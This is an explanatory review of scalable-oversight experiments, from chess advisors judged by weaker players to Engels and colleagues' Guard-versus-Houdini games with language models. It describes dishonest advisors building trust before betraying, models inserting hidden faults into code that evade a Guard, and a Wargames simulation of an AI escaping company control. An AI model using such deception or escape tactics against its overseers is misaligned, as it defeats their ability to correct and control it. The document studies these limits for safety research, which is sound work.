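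For each advisor, the script randomly samples 200 cases of bad advice and 200 of good advice. The overseer receives the advisor's move and the six half-moves that the advisor predicts will follow. It plays through this line and an equally long line of its own, searches 500 nodes from the end of each, and chooses the move whose line scores better. As a control, the overseer also compares the two moves without the lines, by searching a total of 1,000 nodes from the original position.

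The table gives the number of correct judgements out of 400, and three curves fitted to the five results. All values except the gaps and the counts are percentages.

| Gap (Elo) | Correct | Accuracy | Straight line | Logistic | Plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 312 | 78 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| 500 | 292 | 73 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| 750 | 260 | 65 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| 1,000 | 232 | 58 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
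| 1,250 | 216 | 54 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| 1,750 | not tested | | 40.4 | 38.2 | 50.6 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The first four are clearly above chance, but the last, at 216 correct out of 400, is only 1.6 standard errors above 50%. Detecting a true accuracy of 54% reliably would take about 1,220 judgements. Errors in the gaps matter less, because accuracy falls by about 2.5 percentage points for every 100 Elo, so an error of 50 Elo corresponds to a change in accuracy of little more than one percentage point.

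### Choosing a curve

A straight line is adequate over a narrow range of gaps where accuracy stays well away from its limits. Its slope is easy to report: here, accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points per 100 Elo. But the line is unbounded, so it predicts accuracy above 100% when the advisor is more than about 600 Elo points weaker than the overseer.

The logistic curve is a straight line in the log-odds, so it stays between 0 and 100%. It is the natural choice if success behaves like the result of a game, since the Elo formula is also a logistic curve. In its basic form, though, it falls towards zero at large gaps. The overseer would then nearly always reject good advice and accept bad advice, which is possible with a skilled deceiver but would be odd with an honest advisor.

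The third curve levels off at both ends. Here it is

accuracy = 50 + 32 / (1 + e^((gap − 735)/255)).

The curve levels off at 50% at large gaps, on the assumption that a heavily outclassed overseer can only guess. At small gaps it levels off at 82%, because even a well-matched overseer gets some positions wrong. Engels and colleagues used a version made of straight segments for language models, flat at both ends and sloped in between. Such a curve has up to four adjustable numbers, two for the heights of the plateaus and two for the position and steepness of the slope, and five points can hardly determine them. The experimenter should test at least two gaps on each suspected plateau and three on the slope, or fix a plateau in advance for a stated reason, as this example does with the 50%.

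Within the tested range, the three curves never differ by more than about 1.3 points, so these data aren't enough to choose between them. Comparing how well they fit would mostly reflect noise. A more informative test is to leave out the result at the largest gap, fit each curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the missing point. Fitted to the first four results, the straight line predicts 51.5% at a gap of 1,250 and the logistic curve predicts 50.0%, compared with an observed value of 54%. Both predictions are too low, which hints that the curve is flattening, but neither misses by as much as two standard errors.

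At a gap of 1,750, the same three curves predict 40%, 38% and 51%. The first two imply that the advisor's lines mislead the overseer, and the third implies that the overseer is only guessing. The usual error bands don't show this disagreement, because each band assumes that its own curve has the right shape. With game engines, the experimenter can test this gap by running a stronger advisor. Telling 40% from 50% takes the same 194 judgements as telling 60% from 50%, but it requires a longer list of positions because the stronger advisor will be wrong less often. Developers who have to predict how well people will oversee future AI systems can't yet test the larger gap, so their choice of curve may determine their prediction.

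## What experiments with unequal players have found

No published study appears to have varied an engine's strength step by step while measuring how well a weaker party judges its advice. Several experiments with unequal players have come close. They show how much good advice helps, whether a weak judge can rank stronger players, what people do when some of their advisors are lying, and how much a strong model can learn from weak teachers.

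### What a few good moves are worth

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured how much a chess player gains by cheating on only a few moves. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at a UCI_Elo setting of 1500. A third copy, the helper, was set to 3190 and could replace White's move a limited number of times per game. Keren ran a million games for each condition, so the standard error of each average score is below 0.001. The randomness in Stockfish's weakened play kept the games from repeating, and 100,000 of them reached almost 100,000 different positions by White's tenth move.

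The table gives White's average score under three rules for when the helper steps in.

| Moves allowed | Random timing | Threshold rule | Look-ahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | |
| 5 | 0.585 | | |

Under the threshold rule, the script simulates ten choices of move at White's strength and ten at the helper's, and compares White's average expected score after each set. If the helper's average is higher by at least a fixed threshold, the helper plays its best move. The best threshold for a single intervention was 0.205 points. With three interventions, the thresholds were 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193, so the helper needed a smaller gain to use the earlier ones.

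The look-ahead rule compares the gain from intervening now with the largest gain the helper can expect from waiting. Keren estimated the gain from waiting with a statistical model trained on 100,000 games. For both rules, Keren first corrected Stockfish's expected scores using the actual results of games at this level, because weak players often fail to win positions that Stockfish rates as nearly won.

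One strong move timed by the threshold rule raised White's score from 0.515 to 0.705, equivalent to playing about 140 Elo points stronger over the whole game. Two such moves were equivalent to about 255 points. One strong move at a random moment gave no gain, and five gave less than a single move timed by the rule. The helper was equally strong in every column, so the rule's advantage comes entirely from knowing when the helper's advice matters.

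In this experiment the helper had that knowledge, and White always followed its advice. The results therefore measure how much good advice helps a player that never has to judge it. Real overseers have to decide when to ask for help and whether to believe the answer. Keren's set-up could test the first ability if White chose when to call the helper. A score near 0.51 would mean that White's requests were no better timed than random ones, and a score near 0.70 would mean that White could identify when it needed help. Testing the second ability would require a helper that sometimes gives bad advice.

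Keren never varied the gap, although the method works at any pair of settings. Matches that Flick and colleagues played between Stockfish settings suggest that the nominal gap of 1,690 points is also a poor guide to the real one. Their 2500 setting lost 18 of its 400 games against the lowest setting, all by checkmate and mostly in very long games. Some of the helper's value in Keren's games probably came from overruling the random mistakes that Stockfish makes at a setting of 1500, rather than from looking further ahead than White.

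People may gain less than engines do from the same advice. Keren compared the engine games with Lichess games between people rated 1500 to 1520. After reaching a position with a corrected expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Across all cases compared, people scored about 0.08 lower than engines, so Keren estimates that a person given one well-timed move would score roughly 0.63.

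Anyone repeating the study at several gaps would need to find new thresholds for each gap. Finding three thresholds by playing games took over a month on a 32-core server. Keren then built a simulation that samples from recorded evaluations without running the engine. Its thresholds for three interventions scored 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the originals. It found thresholds for four interventions in about eight hours.

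### Whether a weak judge can rank stronger players

In 2006, Guid and Bratko used a chess program called Crafty to compare the world champions by their moves in championship matches between 1886 and 2006. Most of the champions were stronger than the program. Each champion's score was the average difference, in pawns, between Crafty's evaluation of the move it rated best and its evaluation of the move the champion played, so a lower score was better. Guid and Bratko left out the first eleven moves of each game and positions where one side was already clearly winning.

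At depth 12, José Raúl Capablanca had the best score of the fourteen champions, at 0.101, followed by Vladimir Kramnik at 0.107. Wilhelm Steinitz had the worst, at 0.226. These figures come from Guid's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, which also reports results from weaker judges.

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) repeated the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12. At each depth, Crafty also followed captures and similar forcing moves until the position was quiet. This comes close to an oversight-versus-gap curve, since the players stay the same while the judge goes from very weak to fairly strong. The champions' scores generally improved as Crafty searched deeper, but their order changed little. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept their places relative to the rest at every depth, and a search of two or three half-moves already gave a reasonable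 ranking.

To test how much this depended on the sample, the researchers drew 100 random sets of 500 positions for each player. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of set and depth. For most players, the standard deviation of average rank across depths was less than one place. However, the difference in score between champions was statistically significant for only 48 of the 91 possible pairs.

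#### Why a weak judge can get the order right

Guid and Bratko explained the result with a simple model. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p and the judge finds it with probability c. When either of them goes wrong, they pick one of n inferior moves at random, independently of each other. The judge gives the player credit whenever the two choose the same move, so

share of moves credited = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n.

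Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and each position has ten inferior moves. A player who is right 90% of the time gets credit for 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 63.3% of moves. Players who are right 80% and 70% of the time get credit for 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the judge doesn't favour the player of its own strength. In this model, any judge that does better than choosing at random will rank the players correctly, given enough positions.

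How many positions are enough depends heavily on the judge. A judge that is right only 20% of the time would score the two better players at 18.8% and 17.6%. Telling those apart takes roughly 20 times as many positions as telling 63.3% from 56.6%. If an overseer's judgements are independent of the advisor's mistakes, a larger gap mostly means that supervision requires more positions.

#### Criticisms and replies

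The model's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are independent. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, argued that the method measures who played most like Crafty. The version of Crafty used as judge would get a perfect score by definition. Riis expected Crafty to rank engines stronger than itself roughly in reverse order of strength, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty.

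The ranking in this example depends on how often the judge and the player make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the 70% judge and the 70% player are both wrong in 9% of positions. Suppose instead that they are both wrong in 20% of positions and choose the same inferior move in half of those. They are then both right in 60% of positions and agree on a bad move in 10%, so the weakest player gets credit for 70% of its moves. That puts it ahead of the strongest player, which still gets credit for 63.3%.

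Guid and Bratko could test this only indirectly, by changing the judge. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports results from Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, all stronger than Crafty. Each program placed Capablanca first, then a control group of the other champions, then Euwe and Steinitz. In a full reanalysis with Rybka 3, Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov, and Fischer did considerably better than under Crafty. So similarity to the judge affected some rankings but doesn't explain the broad order. The four programs may still share some preferences, since all combine search with an evaluation function.

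Riis also gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty misjudged. At depth 12 it marked down a winning bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short by more than two pawns, and did not list it among its twenty best moves. Guid's thesis includes a similar case, a position from the 1961 championship match. Crafty chose a capture at depths 2 to 7, then changed its choice at almost every depth. Only at depth 12 did it choose the knight move that Mikhail Tal had played.

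A judge like this can compare two players over thousands of moves, because many of its errors cancel out, but it can't reliably determine whether a particular surprising move is brilliant or a blunder. An overseer could therefore use it to choose between two advisors for long-term use, but not to stop a single disastrous action. The champions were also trying to win, whereas a dishonest advisor could learn which mistakes the judge misses and make those.

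Playing style is another problem. Capablanca preferred simple positions, where any strong player makes fewer mistakes. Guid and Bratko devised a measure of difficulty based on how often, and by how much, the program's preferred move changed as it searched deeper. The champions' errors increased with this measure, and Capablanca's positions were easier than most. Guid and Bratko concluded that his score should be interpreted with this in mind, and that the problem needs more work. One reader pointed out that Capablanca lost the 1927 title match to Alekhine, and asked how often the loser of a match scored better on move quality than the winner.

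Later rankings used more computing power. Charles Sullivan analysed 617,446 positions from the champions' whole careers and got a somewhat different order, but he limited the engine's search by time instead of depth. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine on 640 processors to analyse more than two million positions. Alliot predicted match results between players of different eras, such as 57:43 for Carlsen against Smyslov.

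These rankings can't show how often a weak judge is right, because nobody knows the true order of players who never met. The stability across depths shows that a weak version of a program usually agrees with a strong one, but both could be wrong. An experiment with engines of known strength would avoid this problem. A weaker engine could score their moves, and the experimenter could see how much stronger than the judge the engines can be before it ranks them incorrectly. If Riis is right, the order should eventually reverse.

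### A player with honest and dishonest advisors

Members of an online forum about AI safety organised the Deception Chess games in 2023 as a small-scale version of asking advanced AI systems to help make AI safe without knowing which systems are honest. They completed two games.

*Deception Chess* describes the first experiment, in which three stronger players, one honest and two dishonest, advised a weaker one. On the US Chess Federation's scale, the player's strength was roughly 800 to 900 and the advisors' about 1500 to 1600. Their opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com program with a nominal rating of 1600, which the organiser put at 1200 to 1300 on the federation's scale. The ideal opponent would always beat the player and always lose to the advisors, but the gap between the player and the advisors was too small to find one. The player and advisors discussed the moves in a chat for about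 two and a half hours.

The player won, but gave a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisors was the honest one. That advisor had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, planning to betray the player later, but the opponent's position collapsed before it could. At move 21, the honest advisor recommended a queen move that was a mistake. The dishonest advisor invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, the player believed it, and engine analysis later showed it was correct. Near the end, the honest advisor suggested a winning simplification, but the player rejected it as too suspicious.

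The player mainly judged the moves rather than the advisors. The player strongly favoured moves that all three advisors agreed on, and counted risky positions against a move even when the advisors liked them. The player reported that judging a suggested move was much easier than thinking of one, and that the advice had led to better moves than usual.

The second game had a larger gap. The player was new to chess, the three advisors had Chess.com ratings of about 1900, and the opponent was Komodo 10, nominally rated 1400. The player lost, and the decisive mistake was capturing a rook with a knight, a move that a dishonest advisor had suggested and the honest one had called a horrible blunder. The group was short of time, and the player made the move at once. Afterwards the player was certain that the advisor who suggested it had been lying. When told there was a second liar, the player identified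 that one too, with 90% confidence.

The player who won had trusted the wrong advisor, while the player who lost had recognised the liars. An experimenter who measured only who won could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether oversight worked from one who measured only whether the player recognised the liars. It would be better to record both the quality of each decision and the overseer's belief about each advisor.

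The organiser noted with some concern that the dishonest advisors had a much greater advantage in the second game. The honest advisor could discuss lines only a move or two deep with a beginner, and otherwise had to rely on general principles, which the two dishonest advisors could use just as easily. This is a plausible explanation of how a larger gap hurts oversight, but two games are too few to test it. A single win is statistically compatible with any true winning chance above 2.5%, and a single loss with any below 97.5%. The games also differed in the opponent, the advisors, and whether the player knew how many liars there were. Neither game had a control with only honest advisors or with no advisors.

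The second player also had trouble with chess notation and made at least one unintended move because of it. The organiser treated this as a flaw in the experiment. A commenter replied that people who ask an AI system for help with work they barely understand will be confused in the same way, and that good advisors should notice the confusion and deal with it. Another commenter thought that a test of deception should start with a player who knows the basics, since a beginner might lose even with three honest advisors. A control game with three honest advisors would show how much confusion hurts the player's results when no one is lying.

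The advisors were skilled amateurs, so the honest ones sometimes gave bad advice and the dishonest ones sometimes gave good advice by accident. One dishonest advisor thought they had played too poorly for anyone to learn much from the game about a superhuman deceiver. Each game also took an evening and required five suitable volunteers, or four volunteers and a program. One commenter later suggested automating the games by giving language models access to engines of various strengths, so that experimenters could set the capability gap and run hundreds of games.

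### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's answers

An overseer can also supervise by supplying the answers that a stronger system learns from. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that a large model trained on a small model's solutions to chess puzzles recovered less of the performance gap between the two as that gap widened. The details of their study still matter for designing a chess experiment, although OpenAI has long since replaced the GPT-4 models they used.

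Burns and colleagues trained each weak model on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with correct solutions, had it solve another 50,000, and trained the strong model on those answers, right or wrong. They then tested the strong model on 5,000 new puzzles. All the models' original training had included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the experiment tested how well weak supervision could bring out some relevant knowledge the strong model already had.

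Strong models trained by much weaker ones sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same strong models with no puzzle training. The performance gap recovered doesn't show this, because it compares the trained model with its supervisor and not with the same model before training. In a hypothetical case where the supervisor solves 10% of puzzles and the strong model solves 40% before training and 30% after, the measure is positive even though the supervision did harm. Experiments should always include the untrained strong model as a baseline.

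Crossing the gap in several steps helped on the puzzles. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one again, which supervised the strongest. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles. With direct supervision, the strong model's accuracy levelled off as the gap grew, but with two models in between it kept rising. The improvement was greatest for the largest students. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This didn't surprise Burns and colleagues, because recovery in those settings had not fallen as the gap grew.

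They also tried training only on easy puzzles. Even training on puzzles rated 800 or lower improved the models' average performance on the full test set. But training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. This is discouraging for overseers who can supply correct answers only to questions within their own range.

#### Choosing which answers to trust

Burns and colleagues had little success training the strong model only on the answers the weak model was most confident about. This helped when the weak model's answers were very poor, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) returns to Lichess puzzles with a better filter. It trains a separate function to predict when the weak model's answer can be trusted, then trains the strong model only on the highest-scoring answers.

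One weak teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, had an accuracy of 6.9% on the puzzles. Its students, which had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, reached between 14.9% and 39.9% when trained on correct answers. With the trust filter, students closed essentially all of the gap to those figures and often exceeded them. With an OLMo2 teacher whose accuracy was 28.5%, the filter closed only part of the gap. Across both families, students trained with the filter did significantly better than students trained on correct answers in four of eight pairings and about equally well in one.

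A teacher that solves only 6.9% of puzzles still gets about 3,450 out of 50,000 right, and a strong student can learn a lot from those if a filter picks them out. So a large gap does not always lead to the low recovery seen in 2023. But the researchers trained the filter on puzzles with known solutions. An overseer of a system better than any human would have such solutions only for questions that people can already answer or check. The Lichess experiment also drew training and test puzzles from the same source, so it doesn't show whether a filter trained on easy puzzles would work on hard ones.

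The amount of training data also matters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, in ordinary language modelling, a large student outperforms its smaller teacher only when trained on a limited amount of the teacher's output. With enough data, it matches the teacher. Burns and colleagues expected the same, because a student trained on unlimited answers from a supervisor should also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. An experiment that varies the capability gap should therefore keep the number of labels fixed, or differences in the results may be due to the amount of data instead of the gap.

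### Learning from players below a rating cap

A model can also become better than the people it imitates without being given any correct answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of human chess games. From about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023, they kept only those by players below a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received neither the board position nor the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

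The models' ratings came from 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues had first calibrated those levels on Lichess, using Maia networks as opponents. The models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated below 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

The improvement appeared only when the models nearly always played the move to which they gave the highest probability. Suppose three equally common kinds of player each find the right move 60% of the time in some position and otherwise make different mistakes. A model that picks moves in proportion to how often these players choose them will also be right 60% of the time. A model that always picks the most common move is in effect taking a majority vote, so it will be right every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a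 model of the first kind can't outperform the best player it learned from, but one of the second kind sometimes can.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated below 1000, always playing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Playing this way also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move, from 22.6% to 29.6%. As in Keren's experiment, a game between weak players depends on a small number of moves, and avoiding a blunder on one of them helps a lot.

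Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. In common positions, players below 1500 did choose from a narrower range of moves than players below 1000, so there may have been fewer individual mistakes for a vote to remove. But all three models ended up near 1500, which would also happen if a model of this size, playing without seeing the board, couldn't get much better. Training the same model on games without a cap would help distinguish the two explanations.

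*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with invented facts instead of chess. The researchers simulated experts who each knew part of a large collection of facts and were wrong about the rest, then trained a small language model on the experts' writing. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model got more than 80% right. It could also do better than any single expert if the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. In a third case, the researchers tested questions that required combining facts from two experts, which no majority vote could answer.

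These results apply to building overseers as well as to training advisors. Several weak overseers who vote could judge better than any one of them, and a Maia network that always plays its most likely move may be stronger than the players it was trained to imitate. Both gains depend on individuals making different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, and Abreu and colleagues note that people without expertise often share the same misconceptions. If most players rated below 1000 fall for the same trap, the most common move in that position will be the losing one.

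## Oversight curves measured with language models

The most complete oversight curves so far come from language models. In work presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Engels and colleagues had fourteen models play games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to maintain it. Every model took both roles, so the results include pairs in which the Guard was the stronger model. Unlike a chess advisor, which may be honest, a Houdini is always hostile.

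### Two ratings for each model

Each game produces a table of how often each Guard beat each Houdini. Engels and colleagues gave every model separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini, because a model that is good at catching deception may be poor at deceiving. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's rating into the Guard's chance of winning.

They chose the ratings that best fitted the observed win rates, which reduces up to 196 win rates per game to 28 ratings. They then plotted these game ratings against each model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general capability. This gives two curves per game, one for Guards and one for Houdinis. To predict how a new pair would do, one reads the Guard's game rating off the first curve and the Houdini's off the second, and puts both into the formula.

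The relationship between oversight success and the capability gap is calculated from two fitted curves, so its accuracy depends on both fits. The published curves don't plot success directly against the gap.

### The double ReLU

Engels and colleagues expected each curve to have three regions. A model below some level of general capability can't play the game properly, and a slight gain in capability doesn't improve its play. Above that level, game performance rises with general capability until the model plays about as well as the game allows, and the curve is flat again.

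They describe this with a formula they call the double ReLU. ReLU(x) is a function common in neural networks, equal to x when x is positive and to 0 otherwise. For a model with general rating g,

game rating = E₁ + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)].

Below g₁ both terms are zero and the rating stays at E₁. Between g₁ and g₂ only the first term is nonzero, so the rating rises by α points for each point of general rating. Above g₂ the two terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at g₂ − g₁ and the rating stays at its upper level, E₂. The slope α is therefore (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁). With α = 2, a model that gains 100 Arena points between g₁ and g₂ gains 200 points in the game.

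Few games show all three regions over the range of models tested. Engels and colleagues therefore compared four versions of the curve (a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full formula) and kept the one with the best score on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

### A counting game as a test

To check the shape, they used a game with a known solution. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because they can always choose a number that makes the opponent's move and their own add up to 5. Each model wrote a short program to play the game rather than choosing the moves itself. The programs then played each other, and a program that crashed or broke the rules lost.

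All three regions appeared. The weakest models often wrote programs that failed to make legal moves. Game ratings rose roughly in a straight line across the middle group and levelled off among the strongest models, which found the winning strategy. The strongest models had higher game ratings as first player than as second, as expected in a game the first player can always win. A few models with low Arena ratings did better as first player than the curve predicted. Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings partly reflect how much people like a model's answers, so the ratings can be an inaccurate measure of its intelligence.

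The test shows that the formula can describe a game with an easy perfect strategy. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because nobody knows where the upper plateau lies for catching a deceptive model, or whether Guards and Houdinis reach it at the same point.

### Four oversight games

The four games that resemble oversight produced quite different slopes.

| Game | Guard's rating as models improve | Houdini's rating as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
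|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, with the steeper slope | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Almost flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the Mafia player (the Houdini), who is secretly eliminating them. Performance in both roles rose roughly linearly with general capability, but detection improved more than deception. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement, and warn that several Mafia players working together, or players of mixed ability, could change the slopes.

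In Debate, two debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, the Guard, picked a winner. The main results use questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and three other sets of questions gave similar curves. Stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The flat Houdini line is less surprising given that the same debater model argues both sides in each win rate, so a stronger debater improves the honest argument as well as the dishonest one.

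Backdoor Code looks the worst for oversight, but the Houdini's steep slope there mostly measures programming skill. The Houdini had to alter a working program so that it contained a hidden fault, and the Guard had to say whether the program contained one. Stronger Houdinis won much more often, and stronger Guards were hardly any better at stopping them. Failing to produce a working alteration counted as a loss, however, and a further analysis by Engels and colleagues found that stronger models failed less often. Their working alterations were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models. The slope should therefore flatten once models nearly always produce a working alteration, unless they also get better at concealment.

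Wargames is a written simulation in which an AI system, called the Houdini, tries to escape a company's control while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates the events and declares the winner. Each pair played 50 games. Stronger monitors did better, but stronger Houdinis mostly didn't, perhaps because all the models proposed the same few kinds of plan. Engels and colleagues reported results for a version they had repeatedly adjusted to make things harder for the Houdini. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the contestants. Since Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, some of the ratings may reflect similarity to the narrator.

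#### Why the gap alone is not enough

On the sloped parts of the curves, the Guard's advantage in game rating is

constant + m_G × (Guard's Arena rating) − m_H × (Houdini's Arena rating),

where m_G and m_H are the slopes for the two roles. This has the same form as the model for testing a grid of overseers and advisors, where the gap is a sufficient description only if the two slopes are equal. They were unequal in all four games.

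In Mafia, a Guard facing a Houdini 200 points above it should do better if both models gain 100 points, even though the gap stays the same, while in Backdoor Code it should do worse. In Debate, strengthening the debaters makes almost no difference, so success depends nearly entirely on the judge's level. A curve of success against gap for any of these games is therefore valid only for overseers of a given strength.

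Engels and colleagues conclude that a game is good for oversight when the Guard has the advantage over an equally capable Houdini, the Guard's slope is steep, and the Houdini's slope is shallow.

### Overseeing in several steps

If a capability gap is too large for one step of oversight, people could try several smaller steps. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

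Let Δ be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D the gap between their ratings in the game. With n equal steps, numbered from j = 0 to n − 1, and with the first Guard's game rating set to zero, the ratings at step j are

Guard: G_j = j × m_G × Δ/n

Houdini: H_j = D − m_H × Δ + (j + 1) × m_H × Δ/n.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

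p(n) = p(G₀, H₀) × p(G₁, H₁) × … × p(Gₙ₋₁, Hₙ₋₁).

In one example from the paper, both slopes are 1, Δ is 500 and D is 300. In one step, the Guard faces a Houdini rated 300 points higher in the game and wins 1/(1 + 10^0.75) = 15.1% of the time.

With two steps, the middle model is 250 general points above the first Guard. As a Houdini it is rated 300 − 250 = 50 in the game, so the first Guard beats it with probability 1/(1 + 10^0.125) = 42.9%. The middle model then becomes the Guard, with a game rating of 250 against the final Houdini's 300, so it also wins with probability 42.9%. The probability that both Guards win is 0.429² = 18.4%. With three steps, each Guard is about 33 points ahead and wins 54.8% of the time, but the probability that all three win is only 16.4%. Two steps are best, although the improvement over one is small.

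The best number of steps depends on which side the game favours. The intermediate step helps in this example because a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general capability. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is best, because each extra step is another game the Guard will probably lose. If the game favours the Guard very strongly, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general capability gap.

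Less intuitively, oversight gets easier if Δ grows while D stays fixed. The Houdinis at lower levels are then worse at the game, which makes the early steps easier to win, and the final Houdini is no better than before.

### What the 400-point estimates mean

The success rates in the table are estimates for nested oversight. Engels and colleagues calculated them from the fitted lines for each game, using the best number of steps and placing the final Houdini 400 Arena points above the first Guard. They ran no experiment at that gap. The largest difference between any two of the fourteen models was 274 points, so the calculation has to extend at least one line past the data. This extrapolation matters most in Backdoor Code, where Houdinis were systematically rated below Guards at the ratings tested, and the 10.0% estimate assumes that the steep line continues.

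The best-looking figure, 51.7%, is also less encouraging than it appears, because it is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin after a single debate. A chain of two steps could reach the same overall rate with 72% success at each step, which would be real oversight. But the best number of steps is chosen from options that always include one, so a single debate across the whole gap must have an estimated success rate of 51.7% or less.

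The four percentages are hard to compare because chance alone would produce a different success rate in each game. In Mafia, if every vote eliminated a player at random, the villagers would win 37.5% of games that began with a vote and 46.7% of games that began with a night. The estimate of 13.5% is well below both. A skilled liar can make the villagers do worse than chance by turning them against each other, but the low figure may also be an artefact of extrapolating a straight line that has no lower limit.

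Engels and colleagues estimate that success falls further at larger gaps, to nearly zero beyond about 1,000 Arena points, which is almost four times the range they tested.

#### The stated limits

Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that they told the Houdinis to deceive. A model playing a part may behave differently from one with its own reasons to deceive. This problem is clearest in Wargames, where the models described plans but never had to carry them out.

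The nested calculation also treats the steps as independent, which gives 18.4% in the two-step example. If the same weakness caused both failures, the steps would succeed or fail together, and the chance of both succeeding would be 42.9%. If success at the first step made failure at the second more likely, the chance could be as low as zero. The formula also assumes that a model the Guard has beaten in a game will then serve faithfully as the next Guard, but winning a game doesn't ensure that.

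The third limit is that Arena ratings stand in for intelligence. The ratings are precise, with 95% intervals of 8 points or less on either side, but they measure which answers visitors prefer. A model could move right on the graph because its makers improved its tone, without getting any better at oversight or deception.

The games also leave out the situation of most AI users today, whose advisor is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right and the people it was helping got 69%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave, a policy that would always lose against a Houdini.

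### How judge strength mattered in 2024

An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), also varied the strength of the judge, though with fewer models. It used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself as judges. These models are all long out of date, but the pattern of results is still informative. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. On some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On most of the others, the debaters and judge had the same text and differed only in ability.

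When only the debaters had the article, judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest. When everyone had the same information, the benefit of debate rose and then fell with the judge's strength. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, and that there was no capability gap between Gemini Pro 1.5 and the debaters. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, and those two showed a small benefit or none.

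The result for Gemma fits the lower plateau in the double ReLU. It also fits a suggestion by Irving and Askell, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. An experimenter who tests only judges below that level would wrongly conclude that debate is useless.

Kenton and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and varied the debaters. They rated five debaters by how often each persuaded the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly when the judge depended on them for the article's contents. Widening the capability gap with more persuasive debaters therefore did not lower the judge's accuracy, which agrees with the flat line for debaters that Engels and colleagues found a year later.

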